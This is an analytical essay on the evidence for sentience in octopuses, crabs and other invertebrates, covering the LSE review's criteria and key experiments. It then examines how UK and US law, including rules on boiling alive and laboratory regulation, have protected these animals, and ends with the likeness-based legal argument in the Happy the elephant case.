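Birch and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies, and two outside experts selected by Defra peer-reviewed their report. The team started from the 1991 list but thought some of its criteria were too narrow and others too easy to meet. One required receptors for opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine, although an invertebrate might regulate its pain with a different chemical. The list also counted any response to injury that was "functionally similar to the human response", but a person who touches a hot stove pulls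 the hand away before feeling any pain. It counted lasting responses too, although even jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, become more sensitive after repeated harm.

The new criteria therefore focus on abilities that seem to need a brain to combine information. The short names in the table's left column are for convenience.

| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | Why it counts |
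|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | nerve endings that detect harmful stimuli | they are where the pain pathway usually begins |
| Integrating brain | brain regions that combine information from several senses | a simple reflex doesn't need them |
| Connection | nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | without them, news of an injury would not reach those regions |
| Drugs | a response to harm that changes with painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the body's own chemicals | in humans these relieve pain or distress |
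| Trade-offs | weigh harm against reward and decide flexibly | the animal has to value both on one scale |
| Wound care | guard, rub or groom the injured place | the animal probably has to represent where the injury is |
| Learning | link harm with a neutral signal, or learn a new way to avoid it | this is more than growing used to something or more sensitive to it |
| Seeking relief | when injured, learn to take a painkiller or to go where one is available, or put it before food | the relief itself seems to matter to the animal |

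Birch and colleagues gave a level of confidence for each criterion and each group of animals. "Very high" meant that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" that it had convinced them although some doubt remained. "Medium" meant they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" meant there was little evidence either way, and "very low" or "no confidence" that the evidence was seriously inadequate or didn't exist. A low rating therefore often reflects a lack of research, and doesn't mean that the animal probably lacks the ability.

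They then counted the criteria that a group met with high or very high confidence:

- seven or eight: very strong evidence of sentience
- five or six: strong evidence
- three or four: substantial evidence
- two: some evidence
- one or none: sentience unknown, or unlikely if good research has shown that the other signs are absent.

A group of animals should count as sentient in welfare law if the evidence for its sentience is strong. If the evidence is only substantial, including the group "may still be reasonable", for example when the evidence for its close relatives is stronger. Birch and colleagues called the scheme a rule of thumb. They considered giving each criterion a numerical weight but thought the weights would be partly arbitrary.

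The rule produces these results:

| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Number | Evidence under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | all except trade-offs | 7 | very strong |
| Cuttlefish | nociceptors, integrating brain, connection, learning | 4 | substantial |
| Squid | nociceptors, integrating brain, connection, learning | 4 | substantial |
| Nautiluses | nociceptors | 1 | unknown |
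| True crabs, such as the edible crab | nociceptors, integrating brain, drugs, wound care, learning | 5 | strong |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | nociceptors, integrating brain, wound care | 3 | substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | nociceptors, integrating brain, drugs | 3 | substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | nociceptors, integrating brain | 2 | some |
| Caridean shrimps, such as rock-pool prawns | nociceptors, integrating brain | 2 | some |
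| Penaeid shrimps, such as king prawns | nociceptors | 1 | unknown |

Birch and colleagues list caridean shrimps among the groups with "substantial" evidence, though their own rule gives only "some". This may be because they had medium confidence on two further criteria for these shrimps. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, the journal version, gives the same grades for crabs, hermit crabs and lobsters, and describes the framework as focused on pain.

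Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. But the test counts every criterion equally, although Birch and colleagues say that seeking relief is compelling evidence by itself and that an animal with no feelings could easily have nociceptors. All ten groups met the criterion for nociceptors, and eight met the one for an integrating brain. A group that met both needed only one more to reach "substantial" evidence, and for clawed lobsters and crayfish it was the criterion on drugs.

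The evidence on drugs is good. Researchers stressed some crayfish with electric fields, then put both stressed and unstressed crayfish in a maze with light and dark arms. The stressed crayfish avoided the light arms and had more serotonin in their brains. When given chlordiazepoxide, a drug for human anxiety, they entered the light arms again. The first study used 267 crayfish, and two follow-ups from the same laboratory had similar results.

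The evidence on nociceptors in crabs and lobsters is less direct, because nobody has recorded conclusively from one. Puri and Faulkes applied acid and alkali to crayfish antennae and found no consistent response in the nerves. Hot water increased the nerves' activity, but the receptors might respond to mild warmth as well. Birch and colleagues still have high confidence that crabs and lobsters have nociceptors, because insects have them and because crabs and lobsters have proteins related to those that detect harm in other animals, from flatworms to humans. They infer this from the animals' kinship with insects, not with humans.

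### Leaving a shell, avoiding a room

Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of other animals and prefer some kinds to others. Robert Elwood's laboratory in Belfast used this preference to test for trade-offs, giving the crabs electric shocks through wires fixed inside the shells. A crab that weighed the shock against the value of its shell should put up with more in a good one, whereas a simple reflex to leave shouldn't depend on the shell's quality.

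In one experiment, the voltage rose until each crab left its shell. Crabs in preferred shells left at 17.7 volts on average, and those in poorer shells at 15.0. In another experiment, every crab got 8 volts, and 4 of the 33 crabs in preferred shells left (12%), compared with 8 of the 22 in poorer shells (36%).

Both results fit a trade-off, but only just reached statistical significance. In the first, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 4.65%, under the conventional limit of 5%. That figure came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give 9.3%, which most scientists would not accept as significant. The two kinds of shell also had different shapes, so the wires may have pressed more closely on crabs in the poorer shells and given them a worse shock.

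Magee and Elwood avoided that problem in 2016 by changing the water rather than the shell. They added the smell of a predator, which should make leaving the shell more dangerous. The average voltage at which crabs left didn't change, but far more of the crabs that smelled the predator stayed in their shells at 25 volts. However, the smell of undiluted mussel, a possible food, had the same effect. Smell clearly changed the crabs' decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that they were weighing the danger of the shock against the danger of the predator. Birch and colleagues rated their confidence as medium.

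The evidence for trade-offs did not merit high confidence for any group of animals, not even octopuses. When Ross offered octopuses hermit crabs that carried stinging anemones, the octopuses attacked, recoiled, and usually tried several more times over the next few hours before giving up. Ordinary learning would explain this. To show a trade-off, Ross would have had to vary the quality of the prey and test whether octopuses accepted more stings for better food.

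The evidence that octopuses seek relief is much stronger. Crook (2021) put Bock's pygmy octopuses in an apparatus with three chambers and noted which chamber each one preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid into an arm of eight octopuses and salt water into an arm of seven others, and confined each to its preferred chamber. The octopuses given acid later avoided that chamber, but those given salt water did not.

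Crook then tested lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Octopuses with acid in their arm came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. Lidocaine made no difference to octopuses without an injury, so the drug was not simply pleasant. The acid had also made the octopuses groom the spot with their beaks and strip away some of the skin, and lidocaine stopped this. Crook also recorded from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain. The acid set off a long period of activity in them, and lidocaine silenced it.

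An octopus can pull its arm away by reflex. Even a severed octopus arm recoils from a pinch or acid but not from a gentle touch. Going to a different room later takes more than a reflex, since the octopus has to remember where something happened and treat the place as better or worse because of it. Scientists also use mammals' choices of place to study how bad pain feels to them, as distinct from whether they detect an injury.

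This is one experiment on one species, with seven or eight animals in each group. The results were clearly significant, and Birch and colleagues had high confidence in them because of the quality of the work. But they extended that confidence to all octopuses, and the case would be much stronger if another laboratory found the same result in another species.

### The marker argument

Birch and colleagues infer feeling from signs of feeling, which scientists call markers. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* gives the idea in brief. An animal should have a nervous system that could produce feelings, and it should behave in ways that feelings would probably help it to behave. Step by step, the argument is roughly this:

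1. In humans, pain goes with certain signs. Messages from an injury reach the brain, painkillers change how we respond, we guard the wound, we weigh pain against reward, and we seek relief.
2. Some of these signs need more than a reflex, and seem to depend on feeling or on brain processes closely tied to it.
3. Rats show the same signs, and hardly any scientist doubts that rats feel pain, so the signs are useful beyond our own species.
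4. Octopuses and crabs show many of them.
5. No explanation without feeling accounts for them so much better that we can ignore the possibility of feeling.
6. So there is a realistic possibility that octopuses and crabs feel pain.
7. It is wrong to ignore a realistic possibility of serious suffering when making laws that affect the animal.

The second step is the most doubtful. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn simple associations without being aware of them, so a crab might too. They reply that several signs together make a better case than any one alone. That is true if the signs are fairly independent, but responding to a painkiller and seeking one out, for instance, are partly evidence of the same thing, so showing both is weaker evidence than two independent signs would be.

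The first and third steps bring in resemblance. Every marker comes from pain in humans or in animals like us, so an octopus passes by being like us in some respect. The resemblance is mainly of mind, with some of body. It doesn't depend on ancestry, since octopuses are only very distantly related to us, or on looks, since the tests would give the same result whatever an octopus looked like. Birch and colleagues draw a comparison with eyesight. An octopus's eye is built very differently from a mammal's, but nobody concludes that octopuses can't see.

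This is a looser likeness than the 1991 list required. That list gave special weight to a structure like the human cerebral cortex, while the new one accepts any brain region that combines information from different senses. But the new list still follows the human example in part. In one study, Crook and colleagues injured one fin of each squid, and nerves on both sides of the body became more sensitive, with some nerve activity lasting at least 24 hours. In another, squid with an injured arm never tended the wound, though they could reach blindfolds close to it, so squid scored low on wound care.

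An injured squid may have no use for guarding one spot. In a further experiment, black sea bass targeted injured squid, which became alert and fled sooner than uninjured ones. Squid did not show this extra caution if researchers had numbed the injury. A squid might feel its injury as a general sense of danger, or feel nothing and merely have sharper reflexes. The criterion can't be used to distinguish these possibilities because its designers had in mind animals that lick or hold the place that hurts.

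### Which animals share a category

Resemblance also affected which animals were reviewed and how widely the results were applied, but much of this resemblance was between invertebrates. There are about 750 species of cephalopod and 15,000 of decapod, and scientists have looked for signs of sentience in very few of them. Birch and colleagues generalised from those few, as people do with mammals, for which much of the evidence comes from rats. If they had graded each species separately, they would have had to rate most as unknown.

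Birch and colleagues also recommended protecting nautiluses and penaeid shrimps, though each group met only one of their criteria. They argued that leaving these animals out would make legal protection depend on which species researchers had found convenient to study, and would confuse people, since few could tell penaeid shrimps from other shrimps. Birch told MPs that penaeid shrimps should get the benefit of the doubt even though the evidence was "really very thin", because Parliament had never demanded evidence on every vertebrate species.

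Penaeid shrimps count as animals under the 2022 Act partly because they are related to crabs. The same reasoning might have brought in insects, which are more closely related to crabs than octopuses are. But Defra had asked the review to consider only cephalopods and decapods, because the debate over welfare law had centred on them. Honeybees are outside the Act mainly because the review did not assess insects.

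In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024), who led the review, counts adult insects as "sentience candidates", along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish, crabs and lobsters. He puts penaeid shrimps in a lower category, "investigation priorities", with spiders and nematode worms, and doesn't list nautiluses as candidates. So by his later judgement, the Act covers some animals with a weaker case for sentience than the insects it leaves out.

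The way scientists choose which animals to study may also favour some of them. Birch and colleagues attribute the choice to convenience and geography. Octopuses have also been the subject of bestselling books, and fascination with them may have attracted researchers, though there is no direct evidence of this. If it has, a rule that counts studies in an animal's favour will make animals that people find interesting look more sentient.

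### Is the bar too low?

The review found no group that clearly failed any of its criteria, so a sceptic could question whether the test can rule any animal out. Birch and colleagues answer that Defra chose these animals because they were plausible candidates for sentience, and that jellyfish would probably have failed several criteria.

But the scheme gives little weight to a negative result. Barr and colleagues put acid or alkali on one antenna of prawns, which then groomed and rubbed that antenna. Benzocaine, the anaesthetic meant to soothe them, also made 37 of 72 prawns flip their tails in alarm, while none did so with seawater. Puri and Faulkes then tried the acid and alkali on two other shrimp species and a crayfish and saw no grooming or rubbing. Birch and colleagues still recorded medium confidence that caridean shrimps tend their wounds. Both results could be right because the species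 differed, but the negative one should make us less sure about prawns in general.

Fisheries scientists such as Rose, who doubt that fish feel pain, would presumably doubt it even more in crabs, whose brains are much less like ours. If pain requires a cortex, no invertebrate can feel it. Birch and colleagues agree with the sceptics that an animal can react to injury without feeling pain, so they don't count simple withdrawal or increased sensitivity after injury as evidence. They also rejected some older evidence on crabs. Dunn and Barnes claimed in 1981 that shore crabs could learn to avoid shocks without using their brains, but they had left out 40% of their data because including it made the effect disappear.

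*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) questions whether weighing gains against losses shows that an animal feels anything. It notes that Birch's book puts great weight on whether animals seem to represent the value of what they might gain or lose, and uses the hermit crab as an example. But a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board and presumably feels nothing, and our own brains balance competing demands as we stand and walk, mostly without our noticing. A crab might likewise weigh its shell against a shock without feeling either.

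This is a good objection to treating trade-offs as proof of pain, and the hermit crab data were already weak. But it applies to rats too. A sceptic who says that a rat's choices show pain and an octopus's do not needs some other reason to accept the rat's choices as evidence, and the obvious reasons are its mammalian brain and its kinship with us. The sceptic's argument then relies more on resemblance to humans than the marker argument does.

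### Is any bar too high?

Critics on the other side think a list of markers will miss minds unlike ours. Veit, in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, welcomes the new criteria but argues that sentience has many dimensions, so researchers need many methods to study how it varies between animals. On this view, the number of criteria an animal meets doesn't measure how sentient it is. Birch and colleagues used that number only to grade the evidence, but a single ranking from "very strong" to "unknown" is easy to misread as a ranking of sentience.

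Pain is also only one feeling, and *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, a reply to Birch's book, argues that laws should protect more than freedom from pain. It would use the LSE criteria to establish that an animal has welfare, and then a profile of five dimensions of experience to find where captivity impoverishes its life. An octopus in a bare tank might be free of pain and still be badly off. Birch largely agrees with the starting point. One of his proposals is headed "Sentience is not pain", and he accepts sophisticated learning, attention, working memory and planning as other evidence that an animal is sentient. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) report that most commentators broadly supported their approach in *Animal sentience research*, their reply to commentaries on the journal version of their review.

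Some scientists see evidence in certain findings that plants or single cells are sentient, but Birch considers this speculation and does not make plants even an investigation priority. According to *The edge of sentience in animals*, a blog summary of the book, the positions he takes seriously include the view that sentience requires a mammalian neocortex and the view that quite different brain structures in invertebrates can produce it. He excludes views that sentience requires language or that plants, single cells or rocks have it.

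Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why Birch doesn't also call it speculative to say that the midbrain is enough for sentience, a theory that supports the case for fish. They think it takes "a sensitive nose" to separate a credible theory from a speculative one. They have a point, since experts have to make that judgement and share our familiarity with animals that move and have brains. But any animal protection law has to limit which animals it covers. Birch told MPs that a law covering all invertebrates would be far too broad. He also advised them not to write the criteria into the statute, because scientists would probably have better ones in 10 or 20 years.

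### Precaution in proportion

Birch's main reply to both kinds of critic is that the law doesn't have to settle who is sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch counts an animal as a sentience candidate only if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. An animal is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard, further research might plausibly change that, and human activity affects it in ways that could matter if it were a candidate.

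People who create a risk of suffering for a candidate animal must consider which precautions are proportionate, but being a candidate does not bring the animal any particular protection. Birch suggests that citizens' panels, informed by experts, should judge proportionality by asking whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar cases.

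This reasoning can justify protecting crabs without certainty that they feel pain. Boiling a crab alive may cause it great suffering, and a cook can often stun it first, which is a small burden compared with the suffering, if it is real. Birch therefore thinks a ban on boiling animals alive without stunning would be proportionate. He thinks a ban on octopus farming would be too, because such farming is very unlikely to meet reasonable welfare standards. There is less evidence that insects are sentient, so he proposes a milder measure for insect farms, a licence that requires signing up to a code of good practice.

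Protection is harder to apply to fishing. Sheryll Murray, an MP on the committee that questioned Birch in 2021, worried that protecting lobsters and squid from the moment they reached the surface could end the country's fishing industry. Birch replied that any rules for boats would have to be feasible at sea. He called dropping an animal into boiling water on land "gratuitous" because there are quicker ways to kill it.

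Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution doesn't always favour the animal. Birch argues that treating a sentient being as unfeeling is usually worse than treating an unfeeling thing as sentient, because the first mistake leads to terrible suffering and the second mostly wastes effort. They reply that this depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does, which is partly what scientists are trying to find out. Someone who most wants to avoid restricting people's freedom without good reason could be just as cautious and not restrict fishing until the evidence of pain is strong.

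Insects show how far the argument could go. There are about 10 million trillion of them. If each could feel one-millionth as much pleasure and pain as a human, and if moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, their interests would vastly outweigh ours. Birch's framework doesn't commit him to adding up feelings in this way, but it sets no fixed limit on the weight given to insects' interests, so the panels have to judge what is proportionate.

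The objection has little force for crabs in a kitchen, because the evidence is reasonably good, the possible harm is severe and stunning is a modest cost to a business. It has more force for insects, which are far more numerous and could be expensive to protect. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that citizens' panels would act boldly against entrenched human interests. If they are right, the evidence would determine which animals are considered, but the protection they receive would depend largely on what it costs people, as it did for the American laboratory mouse.

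## What recognition as sentient has changed in practice

The 2022 Act has been law since April 2022. It recognises animals as sentient but does not itself protect them, so it creates no offence that a fisher, cook or scientist could commit. When ministers agreed in 2021 to add crabs and octopuses to the bill, the campaign group Surge reported that the change would have "no direct impact" on the industry. That was right at first, but recognition has since begun to have indirect effects, changing how people read some older laws and how officials plan to write a new one.

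### A committee that ministers must answer

The Act works through the Animal Sentience Committee, whose reports ministers must answer. By early 2026 the government had answered two of them, according to Baroness Hayman, the animal welfare minister, and its reply to a report on XL bully dogs was due that April.

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires Defra to reply to the Animal Sentience Committee's reports, but not to change anything. Defra's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee views on animals as sentient beings*, for example, concerns glue traps, the sticky boards used to catch rats and mice. Using one in England without a licence is an offence, but shops may still sell them, and the committee concluded that this put people at significant risk of breaking the law. Defra replied that it had worked to publicise the rules, and accepted that some people might be confused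 to find the traps legally on sale.

### Which laws cover octopuses and which cover crabs

The committee also gives opinions that require no response, such as its January 2026 comparison of legal definitions. When the committee sent the comparison to MPs in February, as Meredith and Hawkins (2026), its chair noted that it was not a formal report and that the government did not have to respond. The table below applies those definitions to three animals.

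| Law | What it governs | Octopus | Crab | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | ministers' policies | yes | yes | no |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | cruelty and neglect | no | no | no |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | experiments | yes | no | no |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 | conditions on farms | no | no | no |
| Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations 2015 | killing | yes | yes | yes |
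| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | who may treat animals | no | no | no |
| Veterinary Medicines Regulations | medicines | yes | yes | yes |
| Zoo Licensing Act 1981 | zoos | yes | yes | yes |

The honeybee counts as an animal under the laws on medicines and zoos, probably because beekeepers treat their hives with medicines and zoos keep insects. The laws meant chiefly to prevent suffering mostly do not cover it.

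The definitions are confusing enough to mislead experts, and fishmongers are unlikely to understand them better. The text sent to MPs said that the 2015 killing regulations left out octopuses and crabs. The Animal Sentience Committee has since corrected this, because one schedule of the regulations covers invertebrates.

The committee believes that all animals deemed sentient should get equivalent protection, however people use them. It therefore wants the 1966, 1986, 2006 and 2007 laws to adopt the 2022 Act's definition, so that a change to that Act would update all four. All four would then cover crabs, and the three that now leave out octopuses would cover them too. The committee argues that people deciding this should weigh their own economic interests fairly against the animals' interests.

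A single definition would put octopuses and crabs under the ordinary ban on cruelty for the first time. It would not by itself make protection equal. Dogs and rabbits both come under the 1986 Act, for example, but dogs get extra safeguards.

The government has accepted the idea for one of the four laws. Defra's White Paper *Our vision for a thriving veterinary sector* (July 2026) proposes to replace the Veterinary Surgeons Act with a law that uses the 2022 definition and changes automatically whenever that definition does. Treating an animal without a licence would be a crime, with exceptions for some tasks done by farmers and owners. In the consultation, some people objected to the wider definition, but Defra kept it, citing the committee's warning about inconsistent laws. It will introduce the new law only when Parliament has time.

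This was probably the easiest of the four to concede. Few people in Britain make a living treating lobsters, and the new law would not affect how anyone catches or kills them.

Extending the 2006 Act would affect far more people, and the government has not decided whether to do so. In *Shellfish* (2026), a written answer from March, the Defra minister Angela Eagle explained that the government was still gathering evidence. She pointed to research on how live crabs and lobsters travel "from sea to plate", due to finish later in the year, and to a planned review by the Animal Welfare Committee. In November the committee still listed that review among the projects it would undertake later.

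Campaigners have tried to speed this up. In Crustacean Compassion's *Join the #PodSquad*, the group and Compassion in World Farming ask people to email Hayman, with the slogan "recognition isn't protection". They chose her partly because, while in opposition, she tabled an amendment to recognise crabs and octopuses during Parliament's debate on the 2022 Act. She is now the minister who would have to propose the next step.

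### Crabs and lobsters in laboratories

The Home Office, which licenses animal experiments, set out its plan for decapods in March 2026 in a letter to its advisers, the Animals in Science Committee. *Regulation of decapods used in science* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that the minister responsible, Lord Hanson, had approved a phased approach. Laboratories will first adopt industry-led welfare standards, with training and voluntary reporting. Officials will then deal with any gaps in the guidance and may commission technical advice. Ministers will consider making decapods protected animals under the 1986 Act only after that. The Home Office promises a roadmap with milestones, but the letter gives no dates.

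Reynolds justifies the delay by the need to build evidence, expertise and "sector readiness". This argument has some merit, because inspectors can't enforce rules on anaesthetising lobsters if nobody has agreed how to do it, and scientists are now asking how to look after these animals more than whether they feel anything.

The government demanded less evidence in 1993, when it gave the common octopus the benefit of the doubt, than it now does for crabs. Crabs are still waiting for protection, although the scientific case for them is stronger than the octopus's was then and an Act of Parliament recognises them as sentient.

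One possible reason is that laboratories use decapods more than they used octopuses, so licensing them would cost more. Nobody can check this, because British laboratories don't have to report how many crabs, shrimps or crayfish they use. The voluntary reports may provide the first figures, though laboratories with poor standards have the least reason to submit them.

### Boiling alive

The practice that campaigners have fought hardest is boiling crabs and lobsters alive, and they argue that it is already illegal. The Animal Law Foundation, a legal charity, put the argument to Defra and made clear that it would go to court if necessary, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). In July 2026 it wrote to the Welsh Government in similar terms, with other groups and legal experts. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under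 the Law* (2026) summarises that letter, and its reasoning goes like this:

1. The regulations on killing forbid anyone to cause an animal avoidable pain, distress or suffering while killing it, and in this part they cover invertebrates.
2. Parliament has recognised crabs and lobsters as sentient, so the law should accept that they can suffer.
3. Boiling one alive can take several minutes and causes it significant suffering.
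4. Quicker methods exist. A competent person can split a lobster from end to end in 10 seconds or less, spike a crab in two places, or stun either animal with electricity.
5. The suffering is therefore avoidable, and boiling the animal alive is an offence.

The 2022 Act changed less than it might seem to, because the English regulations have covered invertebrates since 2015. A court could already have convicted a cook of causing avoidable suffering if it was persuaded that lobsters suffer. Recognition as sentient makes that suffering much harder to deny in court. A defence lawyer could still reply that the Act lists animals only for reviewing government policy, or argue that the suffering was unavoidable, for instance because the restaurant had no stunning machine. That excuse is weak if the cook had a large knife and had learned to kill lobsters with it.

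Defra accepted the conclusion in its December 2025 strategy and promised guidance on which ways of killing decapods comply with the existing rules, "including by clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". The guidance would create no new offence, but it would tell cooks and the local authorities that enforce the regulations how the government interprets the law. The strategy set no date for the guidance. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* (2025), a report for chefs, said details of timing were expected "in due course".

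Eagle said in another written answer, *Cephalopods and Shellfish* (2026), that the guidance was still under development at the end of March. Defra seems not to have published it by early December, almost a year after promising it. Anyone can still buy a live lobster and take it home. Shortly before the strategy came out, Eagle told Parliament in *Shellfish* (2025) that there were no plans to ban such sales.

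The shellfish industry doesn't dispute that the rules apply. In *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), the Shellfish Association of Great Britain expects Defra to rule out boiling, freezing or chilling conscious animals and to recommend stunning, spiking or splitting. It complains that Defra settled the main aims before consulting. The association also had to insist on a cost assessment, which it had not yet seen in January.

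The cost will probably be modest. The association reports that all the major British processors already use electrical equipment to stun or kill shellfish before cooking, and that the main supermarkets stopped selling live shellfish years ago. It has also negotiated discounts on stunning machines for its members. Most of the cost will fall on small fishmongers, restaurants and caterers, which can less easily spread the price of a machine but could use a knife instead.

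Fish Focus, a trade news site, reports that 19 of 30 big companies in a Crustacean Compassion survey had published policies on electrical stunning. Some of those policies may only be promises to run a trial, and others may cover only some species.

The guidance would cover only a small share of the animals. Britain catches more than 420 million decapods a year and imports about 5 billion, according to Faunalytics' *Benchmarking Industry Progress On Decapod Welfare*. More than nine in ten therefore come from abroad, and most of those are presumably prawns killed before shipping, so British rules would not apply to their slaughter. The association also expects the guidance to cover only larger crustaceans killed on land, which would exclude prawns and shrimps.

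### Octopuses and lobsters in the United States

American law has given octopuses and lobsters some protection without first recognising them as sentient, but it gives octopuses very little protection in research. The Animal Welfare Act does not cover them, although Betty McCollum's bill would change that, and the Public Health Service policy applies only to vertebrates. In 2023 the National Institutes of Health asked for comments on proposed guidance on caring for cephalopods in the research it funds. The guidance would not add them to the policy's definition of an animal.

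States have moved faster on farming. Washington banned octopus farms in 2024, and California banned both the farms and the sale of farmed octopus later that year. Neither state had a commercial octopus farm, so legislators could act on their voters' liking for octopuses at almost no expense to anyone, unlike a congressman asked to regulate mice.

Proposals to protect lobsters are mild because the lobster trade is well established. A bill introduced in New York City in November 2026 would ban restaurants and other food businesses from boiling crustaceans alive, with fines of up to $100 for repeat violations, according to IBTimes UK's *NYC Lawmakers Move To Ban Restaurants From Throwing Live Lobsters and Crabs* (2026). Restaurants could still serve lobster, and a busy one could easily afford the fine.

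Supporters of the bill cite Britain as a model. Species Unite's *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive*, a petition for the bill, says that boiling crabs, octopuses and squid alive will be illegal in the UK from 2030. Defra's plans for these animals contain no such date, though the strategy as a whole is meant to be delivered by 2030. The promised guidance covers only decapods.

### Resemblance or cost

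Resemblance to humans does not fully explain how fast protection follows recognition. Octopuses have more readable eyes than crabs, and scientists have better evidence of their feelings. They are better protected than crabs in British laboratories and in aquariums, where new standards will stop visitors touching cephalopods and fish from May 2027. But they are less well protected in kitchens. The 2015 regulations cover both animals, but Defra has promised advice only on killing crabs.

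The disruption a rule would cause better explains which protections have been adopted. The government has acted most readily when few people would have to change what they do, as with the veterinary definition, and American states banned farms when none existed. When a rule would affect laboratories or the whole fishing industry, ministers have asked for more evidence. The expected exemption for prawns follows the same pattern, since a cook can split one lobster far more easily than a factory can deal individually with thousands of prawns. But the evidence of sentience is also weaker for prawns, which may be another reason for the exemption.

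Switzerland and Austria regulate the treatment of crustaceans, which cost them little because they have no coast. Norway and New Zealand regulate it too, despite their large fishing industries, so an economic interest can slow protection without preventing it.

Cost also doesn't explain why guidance that would require so little of the big companies has taken so long. Low priority is a better explanation, and here resemblance to humans may matter after all. Boiling a rabbit alive is clearly a crime, and no government could leave that unclear for a year. Most people object to boiling crabs alive but aren't very upset about it. In a YouGov poll that Restaurant Online reports, almost 80% of the British public thought it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they experience pain, but agreeing with that in a survey takes little effort, and respondents didn't have to decide whether the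 animals do feel pain.

### Insects as the next case

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals sent Defra's ministers an open letter supporting the committee's call for consistent laws and asking for a clear process for deciding when new evidence should trigger a formal review of an animal's status. Veit, one of the signatories, published the letter in *Breaking News* (2026). Andrew Crump, who worked on the LSE's review of the evidence, also signed it.

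The 2022 Act lets ministers add any invertebrate to its list by regulations, but nothing requires them to consider one. Defra chose to commission the review of crabs after years of campaigning. Without a standing process, the next review will probably go to whichever animal attracts campaigners. That would favour bumblebees over fly larvae, whatever the evidence about either, even though farmers raise huge numbers of the larvae for animal feed.

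The letter makes its case for insects by citing the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a 2024 statement that nearly 600 academics have signed. The signatories hold that there is "at least a realistic possibility" that insects are sentient, and that ignoring it would be irresponsible. This argument relies on expert opinion rather than new evidence, and it is weakest for farmed insects, because many are killed as larvae, whose nervous systems are less developed. Birch counts adult insects as candidates for sentience. The committee and the letter both include life stages among the questions a review would have to settle.

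The letter's two requests may also work against each other. In 2022 ministers could recognise crabs easily because recognition changed so little. If other laws adopted the 2022 definition, adding insects to it would immediately bring insect farms under rules on cruelty and farming, and perhaps require some people who treat bees to apply for a licence. The killing regulations already cover invertebrates, so the argument about boiling lobsters could also be used against the way farms kill larvae. Ministers who knew this would have more reason to put off recognising insects. Requiring them to publish the evidence and explain their decision would make the delay harder to defend.

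## Whether likeness to humans should decide who is protected

The Animal Sentience Committee wants British laws to protect every sentient animal, however people use it. In the United States, campaigners have often argued instead that a few species deserve rights because they are so much like us. Critics who also want more protection for animals think this strategy is a mistake, though it looks promising if people do protect the animals that most resemble them.

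### The argument from likeness

Bryant (2007), in *Similarity or Difference as a Basis for Justice*, states the argument in order to criticise it. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. A just society treats like cases alike.
2. Humans have legal protection because of certain capacities, such as feeling, self-awareness and the ability to make choices.
3. Some animals have these capacities too.
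4. No other difference between those animals and humans justifies treating them differently.
5. So justice requires giving those animals equivalent protection.

Equivalent protection for animals doesn't mean giving them all the rights humans have, such as the right to vote. Which animals are protected, and how strongly, depends on which capacity they must share with humans. Sherry Colb, a law professor, chose sentience when she defended the right of a neglected horse called Justice to sue his former owner for the cost of his care. As Bryant (2025) points out in *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?*, sentience covers the most animals but supports only a right not to suffer. Cognitive capacity covers fewer animals but could support a stronger right, such as liberty.

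*Working with and for Animals* (Nussbaum, 2017) describes how Steven Wise, the American lawyer who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, based his case for animals' legal rights on cognition. In a 2000 book, he argued that chimpanzees and bonobos are self-conscious, direct their own lives and can think about their own future. He later included the other great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins. He compared chimpanzees to five-year-old children, who have rights, and pointed out that even corporations have some. His choice of species was partly tactical. He called it "the first salvo in a strategic war" and hoped that other animals would benefit later.

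### What the courts said

Wise's organisation asked courts for writs of habeas corpus, which order anyone holding a person to justify the detention. The writ suited his purpose because judges had sometimes used it to free people whom the law treated as property. In 1772, for example, an English court used it to free James Sommersett, an enslaved man whose owner was holding him on a ship bound for Jamaica.

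The best-known case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. She was the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror test. The project wanted Happy moved to a sanctuary, but did not claim that the zoo was breaking any welfare law. Its experts described elephants' self-awareness, long memories and empathy. The zoo replied that she was healthy, had a history of not getting on with other elephants and might suffer from the move.

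New York's highest court ruled against the project in 2022 in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that this made no difference. The writ, she wrote, protects "the right to liberty of humans because they are humans". This denies the second step of the argument, because if humans' right to liberty doesn't come from their capacities, sharing those capacities doesn't give an elephant the same right.

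DiFiore also worried that a ruling for Happy could disrupt farming and medical research and call pet ownership into question. She noted that people routinely keep cows, pigs and chickens in far more restrictive conditions than Happy's. American officials had similarly cited cost when they kept the mouse out of the Animal Welfare Act. Such consequences are a reason for caution about changing the law, but they have no bearing on whether Happy's confinement was just.

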